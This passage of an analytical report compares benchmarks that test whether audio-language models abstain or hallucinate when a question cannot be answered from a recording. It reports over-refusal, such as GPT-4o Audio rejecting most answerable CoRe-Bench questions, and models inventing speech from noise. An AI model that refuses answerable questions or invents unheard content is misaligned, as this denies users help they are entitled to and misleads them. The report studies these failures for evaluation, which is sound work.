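| Listens but picks the last option when unsure | Pier four | Abstains in 1 of 5 runs | Abstains in 1 of 5 runs |
| Always abstains | Abstains | Abstains | Abstains |

If the abstention option always came last, the first and third models would give identical answers. The version that lists pier four is the matched answerable item, and it identifies the model that always abstains. The silent recording tests whether a model that chose pier four could have guessed it from the text. In that condition, choosing any pier, even pier four, is a hallucination. The silent controls on AudioMCQ can't be used to count hallucinations this way, because the models had no option to abstain.

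The silent recording should be as long as the original, as in *UA-Bench* (2026), a test on underwater sounds. Because silence itself can affect a model's answers, repeating the test without audio, and again with an unrelated recording, would help. The 15 runs of a question are not independent, so each question, rather than each run, should count as one observation in the error bars.

*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) used a similar pairing for images, but without the silent condition. Adding "None of the above" to bird questions that still listed the right answer lowered the accuracy of one model, InternVL2.5-8B, from 61.4% to 55.7%, which suggests over-refusal. As in the text experiments, models almost always abstained when the wrong options came from unrelated subjects, so the option that replaces the right answer has to be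 plausible.

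## Benchmarks that offer a none-of-the-above or "unanswerable" response

Several benchmarks let a model reject a question, either by choosing an option or in its own words. Three of them test some of the same models but give very different results. OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio correctly rejected about half of the animal-sound questions in AQUA-Bench that lacked a correct option, nearly all the unanswerable questions about conversations in CoRe-Bench, and almost none of the unanswerable questions about speech in HalluAudio. Most of the disagreement comes from what the questions require and how each benchmark scores a refusal. The newest models in all three benchmarks date from 2025.

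### Three ways to make a question unanswerable

Kuan and Lee published AQUA-Bench in January 2026. They start with ordinary multiple-choice questions about recordings and alter each one in three ways.

Absent Answer Detection removes the right option and adds "None of the above", as in the earlier example of a barking dog without "dog" among the options. Incompatible Answer Set Detection keeps the recording and the question but takes the options from another category. A model asked to name the instrument in a violin recording might be offered only happy, sad, surprised, angry and "None of the above". Incompatible Audio Question Detection replaces the question with one that can't be answered from the sound, such as what color the barking dog is or who is playing a guitar.

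Most of the questions are about animals, musical instruments and human sounds such as coughs and laughter. The rest come from MMAU, the audio test that many of the control experiments used. For the MMAU recordings, GPT-4o wrote the questions that can't be answered from the audio.

Only the first alteration clearly requires listening, since a model has to recognize the dog to notice that "dog" is missing. It could reject the other two questions from the text alone, because "happy" isn't an instrument and a bark doesn't reveal a dog's color. Kuan and Lee reasonably take high scores on these questions as evidence that models understand categories and know what sound can convey, but such questions don't test whether a model checks its answer against the recording. Unanswerable questions about speech are usually harder to spot. For example, a model can't tell from the question "How long does the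 ferry crossing take?" that the announcement doesn't include this information.

### Scoring only the questions a model can solve

A model that mistakes a bark for a meow will choose "cat" whether or not "dog" is on the list. Its error comes from mishearing and reveals little about its willingness to abstain. To exclude such cases, Kuan and Lee use conditional accuracy, which counts an altered question only if the model solved the original:

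conditional accuracy = (originals solved and altered versions rejected) / originals solved

The table gives the results for animal sounds. The last column is the product of the first two, which is the share of all questions for which a model both identified the animal and detected when it was missing from the options.

| Model | Originals solved | Right option removed | Options of the wrong category | Audio can't settle it | Solved and noticed when missing |
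|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BALSa-MA | 96.4% | 74.9% | 90.2% | 79.5% | 72% |
| LTU | 5.0% | 61.1% | 38.9% | 66.7% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 55.3% | 82.0% | 64.6% | 52% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 86.1% | 51.0% | 86.1% | 80.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.6% | 40.2% | 86.4% | 76.1% | 34% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 91.9% | 23.6% | 78.0% | 25.7% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 96.4% | 20.5% | 83.6% | 86.5% | 20% |
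| Audio Flamingo 2 | 27.8% | 19.0% | 68.0% | 99.0% | 5% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 77.5% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1% |

Most of these models did much better when the options belonged to the wrong category than when the right option was missing. Qwen2.5-Omni rejected 83.6% of the lists from the wrong category but only 20.5% of the lists without the right animal, about the rate expected from picking one of five options at random. Kuan and Lee had developed the best model, BALSa-MA, themselves.

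Something made Audio Flamingo 3 avoid "None of the above" almost completely. It chose that option for only 0.7% of the altered questions, while random guessing would have given about 20%, so its performance was not close to random guessing, as Kuan and Lee describe it. The published percentages fit a set of 360 animal questions, of which Audio Flamingo 3 solved 279. It then chose "None of the above" for only 2 of the 279 altered versions, compared with about 56 expected from random guessing.

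Audio Flamingo 3 may have chosen the wrong animal, as Kuan and Lee suggest, or it may have replied "dog" although that was not an option. Many of the models write free-form replies, and Kuan and Lee use text patterns to extract the answers. A reply such as "(a) Dog" would be an altered option and would count as an error, even though it matches the recording. This possibility is worth checking because the model scored near zero when the options were from the wrong category, and a model that recognizes a dog seems unlikely to call it "happy". Audio Flamingo 3 also did far better on the MMAU questions, where it rejected 48.5% of the lists without the right option, so its problem may depend on how the other questions were worded or how its answers were extracted. Its score also rose when it was prompted to reason about answerability first.

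The AQUA-Bench paper reports another result for this model inconsistently. One passage reports that Audio Flamingo 3 rejected 99.1% of the MMAU questions that can't be answered from the audio. The table and a later passage list that score for Audio Flamingo 2, and the table lists only 9.8% for Audio Flamingo 3.

### What conditional accuracy leaves out

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 93.8% of all the questions correctly. When the right option was removed, its accuracy was 55.3% on the questions it had already solved. The two figures have different denominators, so the difference between them does not measure a fall in accuracy.

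Conditional accuracy is almost meaningless for weak models because it counts only the questions they solved. LTU, an older audio model, solved 18 of the 360 animal questions (5.0%) and rejected the altered versions of 11 of those, so its conditional accuracy was 61.1%. That ranks it second among the 16 models that Kuan and Lee tested without asking for step-by-step reasoning, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the 95% Wilson interval for 11 out of 18 runs from 39% to 80%, so LTU might rank anywhere from below Gemini 2.5 Flash to above BALSa-MA. Across all 360 questions, it both identified the animal and noticed its absence only 3% of the time.

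LTU's 5.0% is also well below the 20% expected from guessing randomly among five options. Its replies probably often matched none of the options. If so, which 18 questions it solved depended partly on when it followed the answer format.

Luck also affects models with mediocre accuracy. Suppose Audio Flamingo 2 recognized some animals and picked one of five options at random for the rest. It would reach 27.8% accuracy by recognizing about 10% and guessing another 18% correctly. Nearly two thirds of the questions it solved would then be lucky guesses, and conditional accuracy would not have removed the effect of mishearing as intended. The problem is smaller for strong models. By the same calculation, luck would account for about 7% of the questions that Audio Flamingo 3 solved.

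Each model is also tested on a different set of altered questions, drawn from those it first answered correctly. A model that recognizes only the most distinctive animals is retested only on those, which may make the missing option easier to detect. Comparing models on the questions they all answered correctly would be fairer, although including LTU would leave at most 18 animal questions.

Conditional accuracy also doesn't detect over-refusal. Kuan and Lee add "None of the above" when they remove the right answer, so the original questions apparently don't offer it. A model that chose this option whenever it appeared could answer every original question correctly and also get a conditional accuracy of 100%. BALSa-MA's high scores could in principle be partly due to this. Researchers could check by adding the option to the original questions and counting how often a model chose it when the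 right animal was listed.

### How much speech AQUA-Bench contains

Nesterenko and colleagues write that AQUA-Bench contains no speech, so they couldn't use it to test a cascade. A recognizer has nothing to transcribe in a bark, a violin solo or the benchmark's human sounds, which are laughs, sighs, coughs, sneezes, sniffs and throat clearing.

However, Nesterenko and colleagues also list MMAU among its sources, and MMAU includes speech. Both statements can be true if Kuan and Lee used only MMAU's questions on music or environmental sounds. Neither paper breaks down the MMAU questions by type of audio.

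The published scores fit 360 original questions each on animals, instruments and human sounds, plus 333 from MMAU, so speech can make up at most 333 of the 1,413 questions, or 24%. If a third of the MMAU questions were about speech, the share would be 8%. The commonly used 1,000-question version of MMAU is divided almost equally between speech, music and other sounds, so Kuan and Lee may have taken just one of these categories, but it is unclear from the count which one.

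The animal results are about recognizing sounds. They show that models often choose a wrong option when the right one is missing, as they do with text, but they can't show how often this happens with speech, such as a ferry announcement. The same method would work for speech if the researchers started with recorded passages and removed the correct option from questions about them.

### Spoken conversations and too many abstentions

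*AHELM* (2025), a broad evaluation of audio-language models, introduced CoRe-Bench, a speech-based test of reasoning about conversations. The test has 2,290 questions about 2,082 synthesized conversations, which have two to five speakers and last 83 seconds on average.

GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote each script around a question such as "What is the favorite music genre of the first speaker?" The conversation had to mention both the right answer and a wrong one, so that a model couldn't answer by picking the only genre mentioned. The other model then tried to answer the question from the text, with the speakers' names hidden. If it failed, the first model wrote a new script. Text-to-speech software converted the scripts that passed into audio.

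The researchers created 208 unanswerable questions, or 9.1% of the total, by replacing original questions with irrelevant ones written by a language model. One example asks about the theme of a winter holiday in an enchanted village where people dress up as animals. They avoided swapping questions between conversations, because a swapped question might happen to have an answer. This makes the labels more reliable, but a model can recognize many of the unanswerable questions by their style without listening. The questions also don't test the harder case where the conversation covers the subject but leaves out the requested detail.

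*AHELM* treats "unanswerable" as the result to detect and reports three measures:

precision = correct abstentions / all abstentions

recall = correct abstentions / all unanswerable questions

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Low recall means a model answers questions it should reject, while low precision means many of the questions it rejects are answerable. F1 is high only if both recall and precision are high.

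The October 2024 version of GPT-4o Audio abstained on almost every unanswerable question (recall 0.967), but about seven out of eight of its abstentions were on answerable questions (precision 0.127). These figures give an F1 of about 0.22.

The same figures give an approximate over-refusal rate. The researchers tested models on up to 1,000 questions from each dataset, and all the published recall values fit a sample with 92 unanswerable questions. In a 1,000-question sample of this kind, GPT-4o Audio would have rejected 89 of the 92. Given its precision of 0.127, it would have abstained about 701 times, including about 612 times on the 908 answerable questions. The last two columns below show the same estimates for other models.

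| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 | Unanswerable questions missed | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (002) | 0.880 | 0.638 | 0.740 | 12% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.946 | 0.518 | 0.669 | 5% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.935 | 0.247 | 0.391 | 7% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.880 | 0.207 | 0.335 | 12% | 34% |
| GPT-4o cascade | 0.989 | 0.139 | 0.244 | 1% | 62% |
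| Qwen2-Audio | 0.283 | 0.213 | 0.243 | 72% | 11% |
| GPT-4o Audio (October 2024) | 0.967 | 0.127 | 0.224 | 3% | 67% |
| Program that always abstains | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.168 | 0% | 100% |

The F1 scores of Qwen2-Audio and the GPT-4o cascade are almost equal and don't show that the two systems make opposite errors. Qwen2-Audio answered most of the unanswerable questions, while the cascade rejected most of the answerable ones.

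Precision and F1 also depend on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. If half of the questions had been unanswerable and GPT-4o Audio had behaved the same way, its precision would have been 0.59 and its F1 0.73. An F1 from CoRe-Bench therefore can't be compared with one from a test with a different mix. The two error rates in the last columns don't depend on the mix.

*AHELM* attributes the low precision of OpenAI's models to a tendency to answer "unanswerable" as much as possible. This slightly overstates the tendency in GPT-4o Audio, which answered about a third of the answerable questions. Its two error rates add up to 70%, so it partly distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

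Some of these refusals may occur because the transcript doesn't show who is speaking. CoRe-Bench's ordinary questions are about a particular speaker, usually identified by order, but the recognizer in the cascade passes GPT-4o the words without identifying who said them. If the transcript mentions both jazz and opera without showing where one speaker stops and another begins, "unanswerable" may be the right response to a question about the first speaker's taste, even though the recording contains the answer. The model that checked the scripts had an easier task because the scripts were written as separate turns.

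This can't fully explain GPT-4o Audio's refusals, since it received the recording itself. It may have had trouble telling the voices apart or been unwilling to identify speakers. Gemini 2.5 Pro had high precision compared with OpenAI's models, which suggests that many of the questions were answerable from the audio. Repeating the test with speaker labels in the cascade's transcripts would show how much of the over-refusal comes from not knowing who is speaking.

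### Questions about speech that isn't there

*HalluAudio* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,720 questions about speech, music and environmental sounds. Two of its speech tasks use another kind of unanswerable question, which asks a model to report words that nobody spoke.

In 172 questions, the model has to report what a man or a woman says, but the recording has no speaker of that sex. In another 192, the question is "What does the speaker say in the recording?", but the recording contains only noise. Neither task offers answer options. The table gives each model's accuracy.

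| Model | Noise only | Absent man or woman |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni2 | 99.93% | 12.94% |
| Kimi-Audio | 8.40% | 82.57% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 6.04% | 3.51% |
| MiMo-Audio | 2.62% | 0.58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.14% | 7.56% |
| Qwen-Audio | 1.86% | 0.13% |
| Step-Audio-2 | 1.56% | 3.49% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 0.11% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.00% | 18.97% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.00% | 0.85% |
| Pengi | 0.00% | 0.00% |

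Subtracting these very low scores from 100% does not give a hallucination rate. To be correct, a model apparently has to state that the speech or speaker is absent. One published question asks about a woman who is not in the recording, and its reference answer is "No female is speaking in the recording." Zhao and colleagues list six models' replies to it as errors, but all six decline to answer or ask for more information, and none invents a sentence for the woman. A model that always replied this way would score 0% without ever hallucinating, so scoring by correctness can overstate hallucination.

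Zhao and colleagues define hallucination as a claim that the audio doesn't support, which is close to this report's definition. But they also call false refusals a "distinct hallucination mode", and they count a refusal as false when the right answer is that something is absent. Those six replies are abstentions in this report's terms.

The published replies to a noise recording are more worrying, because six of the eleven models reported speech that was not there. GPT-4o Audio reported a remark about a crisis in higher education, Gemini 2.5 Flash reported that a woman had asked about a movie, and MiMo-Audio reported the words "Thank you for watching!" LLaMA-Omni replied with an offer to help with the weather. LLaMA-Omni2 replied that it had no access to the recording, and Kimi-Audio replied "I don't know". Pengi answered "static", and Step-Audio-2 answered that there was white noise.

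Only Step-Audio-2's reply is marked correct, although Pengi's has much the same meaning. The other ten replies to this one recording count as errors, but only six of them are clear hallucinations.

LLaMA-Omni2's score of 99.93% is hard to interpret. The score implies that the model got almost every noise question right, yet its published reply to the noise recording is a refusal that Zhao and colleagues list as an error. The automatic scoring may have accepted refusals that the researchers rejected when they read them. The score is also impossible for 192 questions answered in three runs, because a single error among the 576 replies would lower it to 99.83%. It must come from a different number of replies or contain a mistake, so it is not good evidence that LLaMA-Omni2 is the most reliable model.

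The questions seem sound. Annotators checked them in several rounds, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.91. When Zhao and colleagues reworded 1,000 questions from across the benchmark, the accuracy of the five models they tested changed by only 0.7 percentage points on average. The main uncertainty is how Zhao and colleagues classified the replies. Publishing separate counts of invented speech, refusals and correct statements of absence would remove most of it.

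Even with better scoring, the two tasks would cover only a narrow part of spoken question answering. Nesterenko and colleagues point out that HalluAudio's speech questions test perception on short, single-sentence clips. A model can pass by detecting whether someone is speaking and whether the voice is male or female, without having to decide whether a longer passage answers a question about its content.

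### Why the benchmarks disagree

Three models appear in AQUA-Bench, CoRe-Bench and the speech results of HalluAudio. The table shows how often each gave the response the researchers counted as correct for an unanswerable question. The AQUA-Bench column covers only animal questions that the model had solved in their original form.

| Model | AQUA-Bench, right animal missing | CoRe-Bench, irrelevant question | HalluAudio, noise only | HalluAudio, absent speaker |
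|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | 51.0% | 96.7% | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.2% | 93.5% | 2.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 23.6% | 28.3% | 0.0% | 19.0% |

The CoRe-Bench figure for GPT-4o Audio comes from the October 2024 version. The December version had a recall of 89.1%, so differences between versions could explain a few percentage points, but not a fall from 97% to 4%.

Scoring accounts for much of the difference. Suppose a man reads the ferry announcement, a passenger asks what the woman says, and the assistant abstains by replying "I can't answer that". This reply would be correct in CoRe-Bench if the scoring program recognized it as "unanswerable". It would be wrong in HalluAudio, because the assistant should have replied that no woman was speaking. In AQUA-Bench, it would score nothing unless the program that extracts answers matched it to "None of the above". GPT-4o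 Audio could therefore give the same kind of reply every time and score very high on one test and very low on another.

There is some evidence that this happened. In the published example about the missing woman, GPT-4o Audio replied that it can't help with identifying specific speakers. If it often responded this way, its score of 3.5% on that task would mostly reflect refusals. It could also have refused questions about "the first speaker" in CoRe-Bench for the same reason, which would have raised its recall and lowered its precision there. But this evidence is a single published reply, and the low score on noise recordings needs another explanation, since GPT-4o Audio invented speech in the published example.

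The same model can also hallucinate often on one kind of question and rarely on another. If the recording is of a dog and the options are four other animals, a model may choose the closest one because the list implies that one of them is right. An absurd question about an enchanted village has no close option, so it is easy to reject. A question about what someone said assumes that somebody spoke, and a model trained to transcribe speech may produce a likely sentence even from noise.

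How often Qwen2-Audio refuses to answer varies greatly with the task. In CoRe-Bench, it refused only about 11% of the answerable questions. In HalluAudio, however, Zhao and colleagues found that it refused extremely often when asked to count words or compare the speed of two utterances, although these questions had answers. It seems more likely to guess what a conversation is about than to measure a property of the sound.

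Gemini 2.5 Flash may also have had a technical problem in HalluAudio. It correctly answered only 9.84% of the questions about whether two speakers' voices overlapped, far below the 50% expected from guessing yes or no. In a published example, it replied to one of these questions that it had no access to external audio files. Yet in AQUA-Bench it identified 83.6% of the animals, which it could hardly have done without the audio. Either some recordings failed to reach the model in HalluAudio, or they reached it and it wrongly replied that it had no access to them. In both cases, its refusals in HalluAudio are weak evidence of how it responds when a recording it can use lacks the information needed to answer.

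Offering an option to abstain can change the result. Kuan and Lee chose multiple-choice questions because they can score them without asking another model to judge the replies. Nesterenko and colleagues object that offering "None of the above" hints that the right answer may be missing, and that a model choosing from a list can't invent an answer. HalluAudio's noise task avoids both problems, and AQUA-Bench could not have recorded the invented remarks about movies and higher education. But someone has to decide whether "static", "I don't know" and "there is white noise" are hallucinations, abstentions or correct answers.

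## Free-form answers judged by whether the evidence supports them

Answer options limit what a hallucination test can catch. Suppose the passenger asks how long the ferry crossing takes, which the announcement doesn't mention. If the options are four durations and "None of the above", a model can pick a wrong duration, but it can't make up a reason for a slow crossing or a name for the ship. Nesterenko and colleagues also see the last option as a hint, which people don't give when they talk to a voice assistant.

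Some multiple-choice questions can't be turned into open questions just by deleting the options, because their wording depends on them. For example, "Which of the following sounds lasts longest?" can't be answered without the list. When Chen and colleagues turned two multiple-choice tests into open questions, they had to reword 172 of the 1,000 questions from MMAU and 407 from MMAR.

MISHAP-Bench, which Soi and colleagues released in September 2026, uses open-ended questions from the start. It scores each reply by whether the evidence supports its claims, and it does not penalize a model for admitting uncertainty.

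### Seven ways to mislead a model

The benchmark has 12,000 questions about 3,000 clips, divided equally between speech, music and other sounds. The speech clips come from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and Common Voice, for which volunteers read sentences aloud. An audio model, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, wrote four questions about each clip with the help of a text description. For speech clips, this description is the transcript.

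Two of the four questions test for context hallucinations, which are claims about the clip that the audio doesn't support. The other two test for knowledge hallucinations, which are claims about related topics that no verifiable fact supports. The table applies the seven question strategies to the ferry announcement.

| Category | Strategy | Question | The trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Contradicted premise | Why is the ferry leaving early? | It is leaving late. |
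| Context | Absent premise | What does the announcer say about the café? | The announcement contains no café. |
| Context | False negation | The announcer never names a pier, so where should passengers wait? | The announcer names pier four. |
| Knowledge | Niche specifics | What was the first steamship to serve Arran? | The answer is obscure. |
| Knowledge | Unknowable provenance | Who recorded this, and with which microphone? | The sound can't reveal either. |
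| Knowledge | False authority | What does the *Clyde Register of Ferry Faults* say about such delays? | The register doesn't exist. |
| Knowledge | False premise | Since Arran belongs to Ireland, which currency do its shops take? | Arran is in Scotland. |

One false-negation question in the benchmark includes the claim that a speaker never names William, although the name is in the transcript. A false-premise question refers to Alberta as a US state.

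An answer can lack support in the recording without counting as a knowledge hallucination. A model that correctly named the first steamship from memory would pass, even though the announcement doesn't mention it. The context rate is therefore the better guide to how often models invent what a speaker said. But all three context strategies depend on a false statement or assumption. None involves asking for a missing detail about something the recording does mention, such as the length of the crossing.

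### How the judge reaches a verdict

A text model, Qwen3.8-27B, judges the replies without hearing the clips. It receives the question, the reply, the description of the clip and a rubric for that question. Another model drafted the rubrics in a fixed form. For the café question, a rubric might read "Hallucinated if the reply reports a remark about a café. Grounded if it says that there was none or that it cannot tell." The judge has to check the whole reply, so a reply that gave the correct departure time but invented a ticket office would still count as hallucinated.

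For knowledge questions, the judge can search the web up to three times, and it must search whenever a reply gives a specific name, date or figure. If the search refutes the answer, the judge normally marks it "hallucinated". If the search is inconclusive, the judge applies written rules. Under these rules, a guess about who made a recording is acceptable if the reply labels it as a guess, and mishearing the clip counts as an error of perception. A reply that treats an invented source as real counts as a hallucination, even if it only says that the made-up *Clyde Register of Ferry Faults* doesn't cover delays.

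Seven graduate researchers labelled 1,000 replies, and the judge agreed with them on 90.1% (a Cohen's kappa of 0.797). People agreed with one another 4.2 percentage points more often. The question-specific rubrics improved the judge's agreement most, while web search made little difference.

The 90.1% figure is probably too favourable. Soi and colleagues revised the rubrics and the judge's instructions after studying where the judge disagreed with people on the same set of replies, and took the six worked examples in each prompt from that set. The annotators could also see the rubrics as they worked. A new set of labelled replies would be a fairer test.

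A judge that uses a transcript instead of the audio can't confirm claims about tone of voice or background noise. If the transcript contains an error, the judge may also reject a reply that is faithful to the recording. For example, a model that correctly heard "Nets" could be marked wrong if the transcript had "net".

### Results on speech

The table gives the share of replies that the judge classed as hallucinated, for nine of the ten models tested. The tenth, MiMo-V2.5, had a rate of 47.5% across all audio.

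| Model | Speech, context | Speech, knowledge | All speech | All audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.5% | 19.9% | 14.7% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 37.2% | 18.1% | 27.7% | 36.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 29.4% | 31.3% | 30.4% | 53.6% |
| Kimi-Audio | 30.9% | 35.4% | 33.1% | 50.5% |
| Covo-Audio | 46.6% | 43.0% | 44.8% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 38.0% | 56.8% | 47.4% | 63.6% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 48.5% | 63.8% | 56.2% | 64.2% |
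| Step-Audio 2 mini | 58.0% | 66.8% | 62.4% | 71.8% |
| MiMo-Audio | 63.9% | 68.3% | 66.1% | 74.8% |

All ten models hallucinated less on speech than on music or other sounds. Soi and colleagues suggest that spoken words give a model explicit evidence to check a question's premise against.

The judge's errors matter most for the lowest hallucination rates. If it misjudged 9.9% of grounded replies and 9.9% of hallucinated ones, Gemini's true rate on speech would be 6.0% instead of 14.7%, and MiMo-Audio's would be 70.1% instead of 66.1%. The large gap between the two models would remain, but Gemini's rate is uncertain.

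The rates are also a poor guide to ordinary use, because the questions are designed to mislead the model. A passenger who asks when the ferry leaves, for example, doesn't supply a false premise.

Qwen2-Audio's context rate of 29.4% is not directly comparable with the much higher 92.5% that Nesterenko and colleagues found with a plain prompt. They counted any substantive answer to an unanswerable question, whereas some MISHAP-Bench questions have a substantive answer that the recording supports. For example, if the announcer named pier four, the reply "pier four" is grounded even if the question claims that the announcer never named a pier.

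*Senses Wide Shut* (2026) casts some doubt on the idea that speech is easier to check. The study put false claims into questions about videos, and Qwen3-Omni detected only 18.1% of those about what someone said, compared with 30.4% for the source of a sound and 34.5% for background music. On MISHAP-Bench, the same model's context hallucination rate was far lower for speech (38.0%) than for other sounds (82.2%). Perhaps the video interfered with its processing of the speech. The scoring may also differ, since MISHAP-Bench accepts a reply that only expresses uncertainty, even if the model did not detect the false claim.

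### Low rates through abstention

Qwen2.5-Omni had the lowest knowledge hallucination rate on speech, at 18.1%, but it abstained on roughly three quarters of those questions. If the judge accepted all the abstentions, Qwen2.5-Omni hallucinated in about seven out of ten of the remaining replies, in which it gave an answer or accepted the premise.

Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemini 3.7 Flash have almost the same overall hallucination rate, but they differ in which types of question they fail on. For speech, music and other sounds combined, Qwen2.5-Omni hallucinated on 1.4% of the questions about unknowable provenance and 54.6% of those with a false premise about the world. Gemini 3.7 Flash had rates of 34.2% and 25.8%.

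Abstaining is often the right response to these questions, but some of them have known answers, and the benchmark doesn't measure over-refusal. For example, one question asks for the exact date of the atomic strike that followed Hiroshima. A model that declined to give the date of the Nagasaki bombing would pass despite being unhelpful.

### Rescoring two earlier benchmarks

Soi and colleagues tested how much the scoring method matters on two earlier benchmarks, HalluAudio and *AHa-Bench*. The latter has 906 questions, most of which call for "yes" or "no". For each benchmark, they took 1,000 replies from eight open models and compared the original scorer's verdicts with those of human annotators and the new judge.

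On both benchmarks, the original scorer found much more hallucination than the annotators did, while the new judge's results were close to theirs. The original scorers check whether a reply matches the expected answer. *AHa-Bench* uses GPT-4o to sort replies into "yes", "no" and "unknown", and HalluAudio extracts answers with keywords and other rules. These scorers had counted some replies as hallucinations when the model had only admitted uncertainty, corrected a misleading premise or given an incomplete answer that the audio supported. In HalluAudio's published example of the absent woman, six refusals likewise counted as errors.

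The annotators applied Soi and colleagues' own definition, under which admitting uncertainty is never a hallucination. The comparison therefore shows that an error rate is a poor substitute for a hallucination rate, not that the older scorers malfunctioned. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first invents answers to the other 40, while the second invents 10 and abstains on 30. Both have an error rate of 40%, but the second hallucinates a quarter as often.

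The overestimate varies with how often a model abstains, so no single correction works for all models. The overestimate should be smaller in tests that offer (E), "None of the above", and mark it correct when the other options are wrong, as in Kuan and Lee's animal questions and the 17 questions from Wan and colleagues. A model can abstain in these tests without losing a point, and any other letter is a substantive claim. However, a model that abstains in words without choosing (E) may still lose the point.

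Scoring only the chosen option can also miss hallucinations. For example, DeSTA2 chose the letter in the answer key but then mentioned a hallucinated password manager company. False alarms evidently outnumbered such misses on the two rescored benchmarks, but this could differ for a model that gives long explanations.

### The newest commercial voice models

Gemini 3.7 Flash answered MISHAP-Bench's questions in text. There is less evidence about unsupported answers from the newest commercial voice models, which hold spoken conversations. OpenAI released GPT-Live, which can listen while it speaks, in July 2026. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports tests of disallowed content but none of unsupported answers.

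*InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial systems in ten spoken conversations of 22 to 24 turns each. The conversations included 52 probes, which are questions whose right answer depends on what the speakers have already said. In one, the user asks which store to go to without having named one, and a system passes if it replies that the user hasn't said. In others, the user asks about facts that have changed, or why the system said something it never said. The table adds a 95% Wilson interval to each result.

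| System | Probes passed | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 46 of 52 | 88% | 77% to 95% |
| GPT-Live | 44 of 52 | 85% | 72% to 92% |
| Cascade with GPT-4o-mini | 39 of 52 | 75% | 62% to 85% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 35 of 52 | 67% | 54% to 78% |

A failed probe isn't always a hallucination. GPT-Realtime gave no reply in 10 of its 17 failures, and without those it would have passed 83% of the probes. The results don't show a clear difference between Gemini and GPT-Live, and GPT-Live also hands difficult reasoning to a text model, GPT-5.5.

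The probes most like an unanswerable question about a recording were those that asked for information the user had never given. The seven systems tested passed only 40% of these, compared with 57% of all probes. Three of the seven were weak open models, so the commercial systems probably did better than 40%, but each conversation set contained only six such probes, too few to give a reliable rate for any one system.

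The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash. It had also written the conversations, and it belongs to the same family as one of the systems. It judged each conversation three times and gave the same verdict on 98% of the probes, but this shows only that it was consistent. A synthetic voice spoke all the user's lines, without background noise.

Another recent test uses spoken questions but no recording as evidence. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) reports results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. GPT-Realtime-2 passed 83.9% of them and Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime passed 82.3%. On HalluQA, a similar set in Chinese, GPT-Realtime-2 passed 63.3% and Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime passed 71.3%. Both sets measure something close to knowledge hallucination, so a model could pass every question and still invent a detail it couldn't hear in a recording, such as a pier number drowned out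 by a ship's horn.

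## A paired comparison of human and synthesized speech

Researchers often test speech models on synthesized speech because it is cheap and they know exactly which words it contains. CoRe-Bench used it for its conversations and *InteractionBench* for its users. In November 2026, Nesterenko and colleagues published a test of how this choice affects hallucination, in which they asked the same questions about synthesized and human readings of the same passages. A cascade's hallucination rate was 11.1% with synthesized speech and 65.9% with human speech, while the rate for Qwen2-Audio barely changed.

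### A cascade as a measuring instrument

The researchers wanted to know why Qwen2-Audio answers unanswerable questions. It might misrecognize what the recording contains, or it might recognize it well enough but fail to detect that the answer is missing. The output alone doesn't show which failure occurred. For example, when they asked who had printed Luther's writings of 1521, the model answered Johann Gutenberg.

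A cascade can help because it turns the evidence into text. In this cascade, Whisper transcribed each recording and the text model Qwen2.5-7B answered from the transcript. If the text model correctly abstains, the recording and its transcript both contained the information needed to abstain. If Qwen2-Audio still answers the same question, the error probably comes from how it processes the words, not from the sound.

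This inference works best when both systems use the same text model, but Qwen2-Audio is built on an older one than Qwen2.5. Billa had warned about almost exactly this pairing, because the two text models may differ in how readily they abstain. Giving Qwen2-Audio the transcripts as written text would remove that difference.

### Three sets of questions

| Set | Speech | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions | Writer of the unanswerable questions |
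|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesized | Synthesized | 60 | 40 | A language model |
| Human-read | Human | 141 | 235 | People |
| Paired | Both | 88 | 126 | People |

Li, Wu and colleagues (2018) made the synthesized recordings for *Spoken SQuAD* by running Wikipedia paragraphs through Google's text-to-speech system. Nesterenko and colleagues chose 40 passages by hand. They took 30 answerable questions from the original SQuAD reading test and had a model write 30 more that require an inference, as well as the 40 unanswerable ones. Two annotators who had not written the questions then checked them.

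The human readings come from NMSQA, a dataset that Lin, Chuang and colleagues created for *DUAL* (2022) by having 60 people read SQuAD paragraphs aloud. The human-read set uses 40 of these speakers, and its unanswerable questions are the ones people wrote for SQuAD 2.0. Because of Qwen2-Audio's thirty-second limit, the researchers cut every human recording to that length and kept an answerable question only if its answer came before the cut. They did neither for the synthesized set, whose recordings last 31 to 55 seconds, so the cascade had more evidence there than Qwen2-Audio.

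The paired set covers 26 passages that have both a human and a synthesized recording. The questions are identical, and the researchers cut both recordings to thirty seconds, so the main difference is the speech.

Each system answered in its own words under two prompts. The plain prompt only asked for an answer. The abstention prompt added an instruction to use only the audio and to decline in a fixed sentence if the audio did not contain the answer. A set of rules sorted the replies into answers, abstentions and hedges. Every substantive answer to an unanswerable question counted as a hallucination, so no model had to judge those replies.

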